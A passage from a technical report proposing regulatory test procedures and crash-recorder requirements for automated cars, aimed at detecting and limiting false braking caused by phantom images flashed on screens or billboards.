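The study's distance measurements are less reliable than its collision counts. In the simulations of permanent errors, an error was either included or left out for the whole run, with a probability of inclusion between 1% and 50%. If each probability had the same number of runs, about 18% of these runs contained an error. The closest distance to another vehicle was on average 1.73 m shorter than the baseline of 8.62 m. If the error-free runs had matched the baseline, the runs with errors would have had to come 9.5 m closer on average, which is impossible because it is more than the baseline distance.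 Something else must have differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The collision counts are more believable because they were no higher than the baseline when errors were rare and rose steadily as errors became more common.

### A test plan

The limits in the following plan are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set the actual ones. A screen that refreshes 120 times a second can show images for 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 ms. The two shortest durations are less than one frame period of a camera running at 36 frames a second. An eighth condition keeps the image visible throughout the approach.

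| Object | Speeds | What counts as a false response | Highest rate of false responses | Limit for the real object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 30 and 50 km/h | Braking at 5 m/s² or more | 1% | Braking starts at most 50 ms later than without the defence |
| Stationary vehicle | 50 and 100 km/h | Braking at 5 m/s² or more | 1% | Braking starts at most 50 ms later than without the defence |
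| Stop sign | 30 and 50 km/h | Coming to a stop | 1% | Car stops at the line without braking harder than 3 m/s² |
| Lower speed limit | 50 and 100 km/h | Braking at 2 m/s² or more | 5% | Car reaches the new speed within 3 s of passing the sign |
| Higher speed limit | 50 and 80 km/h | Any increase in speed | 1% | None, since a late response is harmless |

The value of 5 m/s² comes from UNECE, which defines a collision as imminent if avoiding it requires braking at 5 m/s² or more. A car has to meet both limits for an object, because a car with its camera disconnected would never respond to a phantom and would therefore pass a test of phantom responses alone.

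A false-response rate of 1% is still too high for a busy road. If 20,000 cars a day pass a hacked billboard, 200 of them would brake. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a false response. Even showing that it is below 1% takes 299 such trials for each combination of object, speed and duration. With 80 combinations, that is almost 24,000 runs, far too many for a test track, so testers have to do most of them in simulation.

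The tester begins with the real camera and detector in a stationary car, shows each phantom at several distances and in different light, and records the detections frame by frame. This captures the effects of exposure time and image processing that a simulator might leave out.

The next stage feeds these recordings into a simulation of the complete driving software. Wang and colleagues, in their stop-sign simulation, randomly deleted detections to match the rates they had measured from at least 400 video frames per distance range. This method suits a test of average detection rates, but it would break up the several detections in a row that a flash produces. Replaying the recorded sequence preserves their order. The simulation should vary when the flash appears and how closely another car follows.

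A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs in June 2026 would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. An especially important limitation for flashes is that a simulator can't show a flash that covers only part of an exposure if it draws a single instantaneous picture for each camera frame. The recordings from the real camera capture such flashes.

The track test then checks the worst cases from the simulation. For each of the five objects, the tester takes the two durations with the most false responses, at the speed where those responses did the most harm. The tester runs each duration 59 times, which is enough to support a 5% limit on the rate of false responses if the car never responds falsely. At five minutes each, the 590 runs take about 49 hours. The assessor should add some unannounced durations so that the manufacturer cannot tune the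 software to the listed ones.

The tester compares the car's reaction times to real objects with the defence on and off. If reaction times have a standard deviation of 60 ms, 40 runs at each setting determine the defence's average delay to within about 26 ms. The tester should also report the slowest reactions, because a defence could make a few reactions dangerously late while barely changing the average.

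The test report can specify the software version with the identification number that UNECE provides for approval-relevant software. If the manufacturer changes the detector, the tracker or the confirmation rule, the tester should repeat the simulation and a sample of the track runs.

The manufacturer of a supervised car may ask for a higher limit on the grounds that drivers will correct some false responses. If drivers correct a share S of them in time, a limit L can rise to

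L/(1 − S)

Suppose 30% of drivers notice the phantom, half of those override in time, and nobody else does. Then S, the share of false responses that drivers correct, is 15%, and a 1% limit rises only to 1.2%. To justify a 5% limit, the manufacturer would have to show that S is 80%. A surprise-trial experiment in a simulator, with braking included, could measure S, but few manufacturers would gain much from it unless almost all drivers noticed the phantom and reacted quickly.

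### What a crash recorder has to store

The new UN rules require vehicles to record and store safety-relevant data, according to The Korea Herald. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the security vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes a data storage system that records operational data around safety-related events.

An investigator needs the camera images to tell whether a car responded to a picture, especially since a screen or projector leaves no trace on the road. A record of speed and braking would show only that the car stopped. Data on the computer's performance would not help much either, because in the small-vehicle tests of *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, the phantom changed the steering but left processing time and frame rate almost unchanged.

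A recorder that keeps only some frames can miss the flash. The earlier formula for the chance that a camera catches a flash also applies to stored frames. With a 10 ms exposure and one stored frame a second, the recorder captures a 125 ms flash 14% of the time and a 500 ms flash 51% of the time. With five stored frames a second, it captures the 125 ms flash 68% of the time. With eight, it always captures at least part of either flash, but measuring the flash's duration to within about one frame requires storing every frame.

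The recording also has to start early enough. A car that reads a sign from 60 m away at 50 km/h reaches it more than four seconds later, and some cars can keep a sign in memory for a minute or more while they wait in traffic. A recorder that saves only the last few seconds before braking would lose the image. The software should save the frames around the moment it first accepts an object and keep them until the car has passed the object's position.

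For each such object, the recorder should store:

- the original camera frames, with their times and exposure settings, from before any merging of exposures
- the detector's labels and confidence scores for each frame
- the time when the tracker accepted the object and when it dropped it
- any sign in memory, with its position and the time of its last detection
- what radar or lidar measured at the same place
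- the command that followed, and any override by the driver
- the car's position and the software identification number

The amount of data is manageable. An uncompressed frame from the 1280 × 960 Tesla camera that Feldman and colleagues list takes about 1.2 MB at one byte per pixel. Twenty frames per accepted object take 25 MB, while ten seconds of continuous video at 36 frames a second take 442 MB.

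The events that trigger a recorder to keep its images determine which phantoms investigators can find. In Regulation No 171, a safety-critical occurrence is a collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical assistance, or that sets off airbags or similar protection. A recorder that kept images only after such collisions would lose every phantom that made a car brake without a crash. The recorder should also keep images when the driver overrides hard braking, or when the object that caused the braking disappears before the car reaches it. Some of these objects will be real pedestrians who stepped back onto the pavement, but a person can tell them apart from phantoms by looking at the images.
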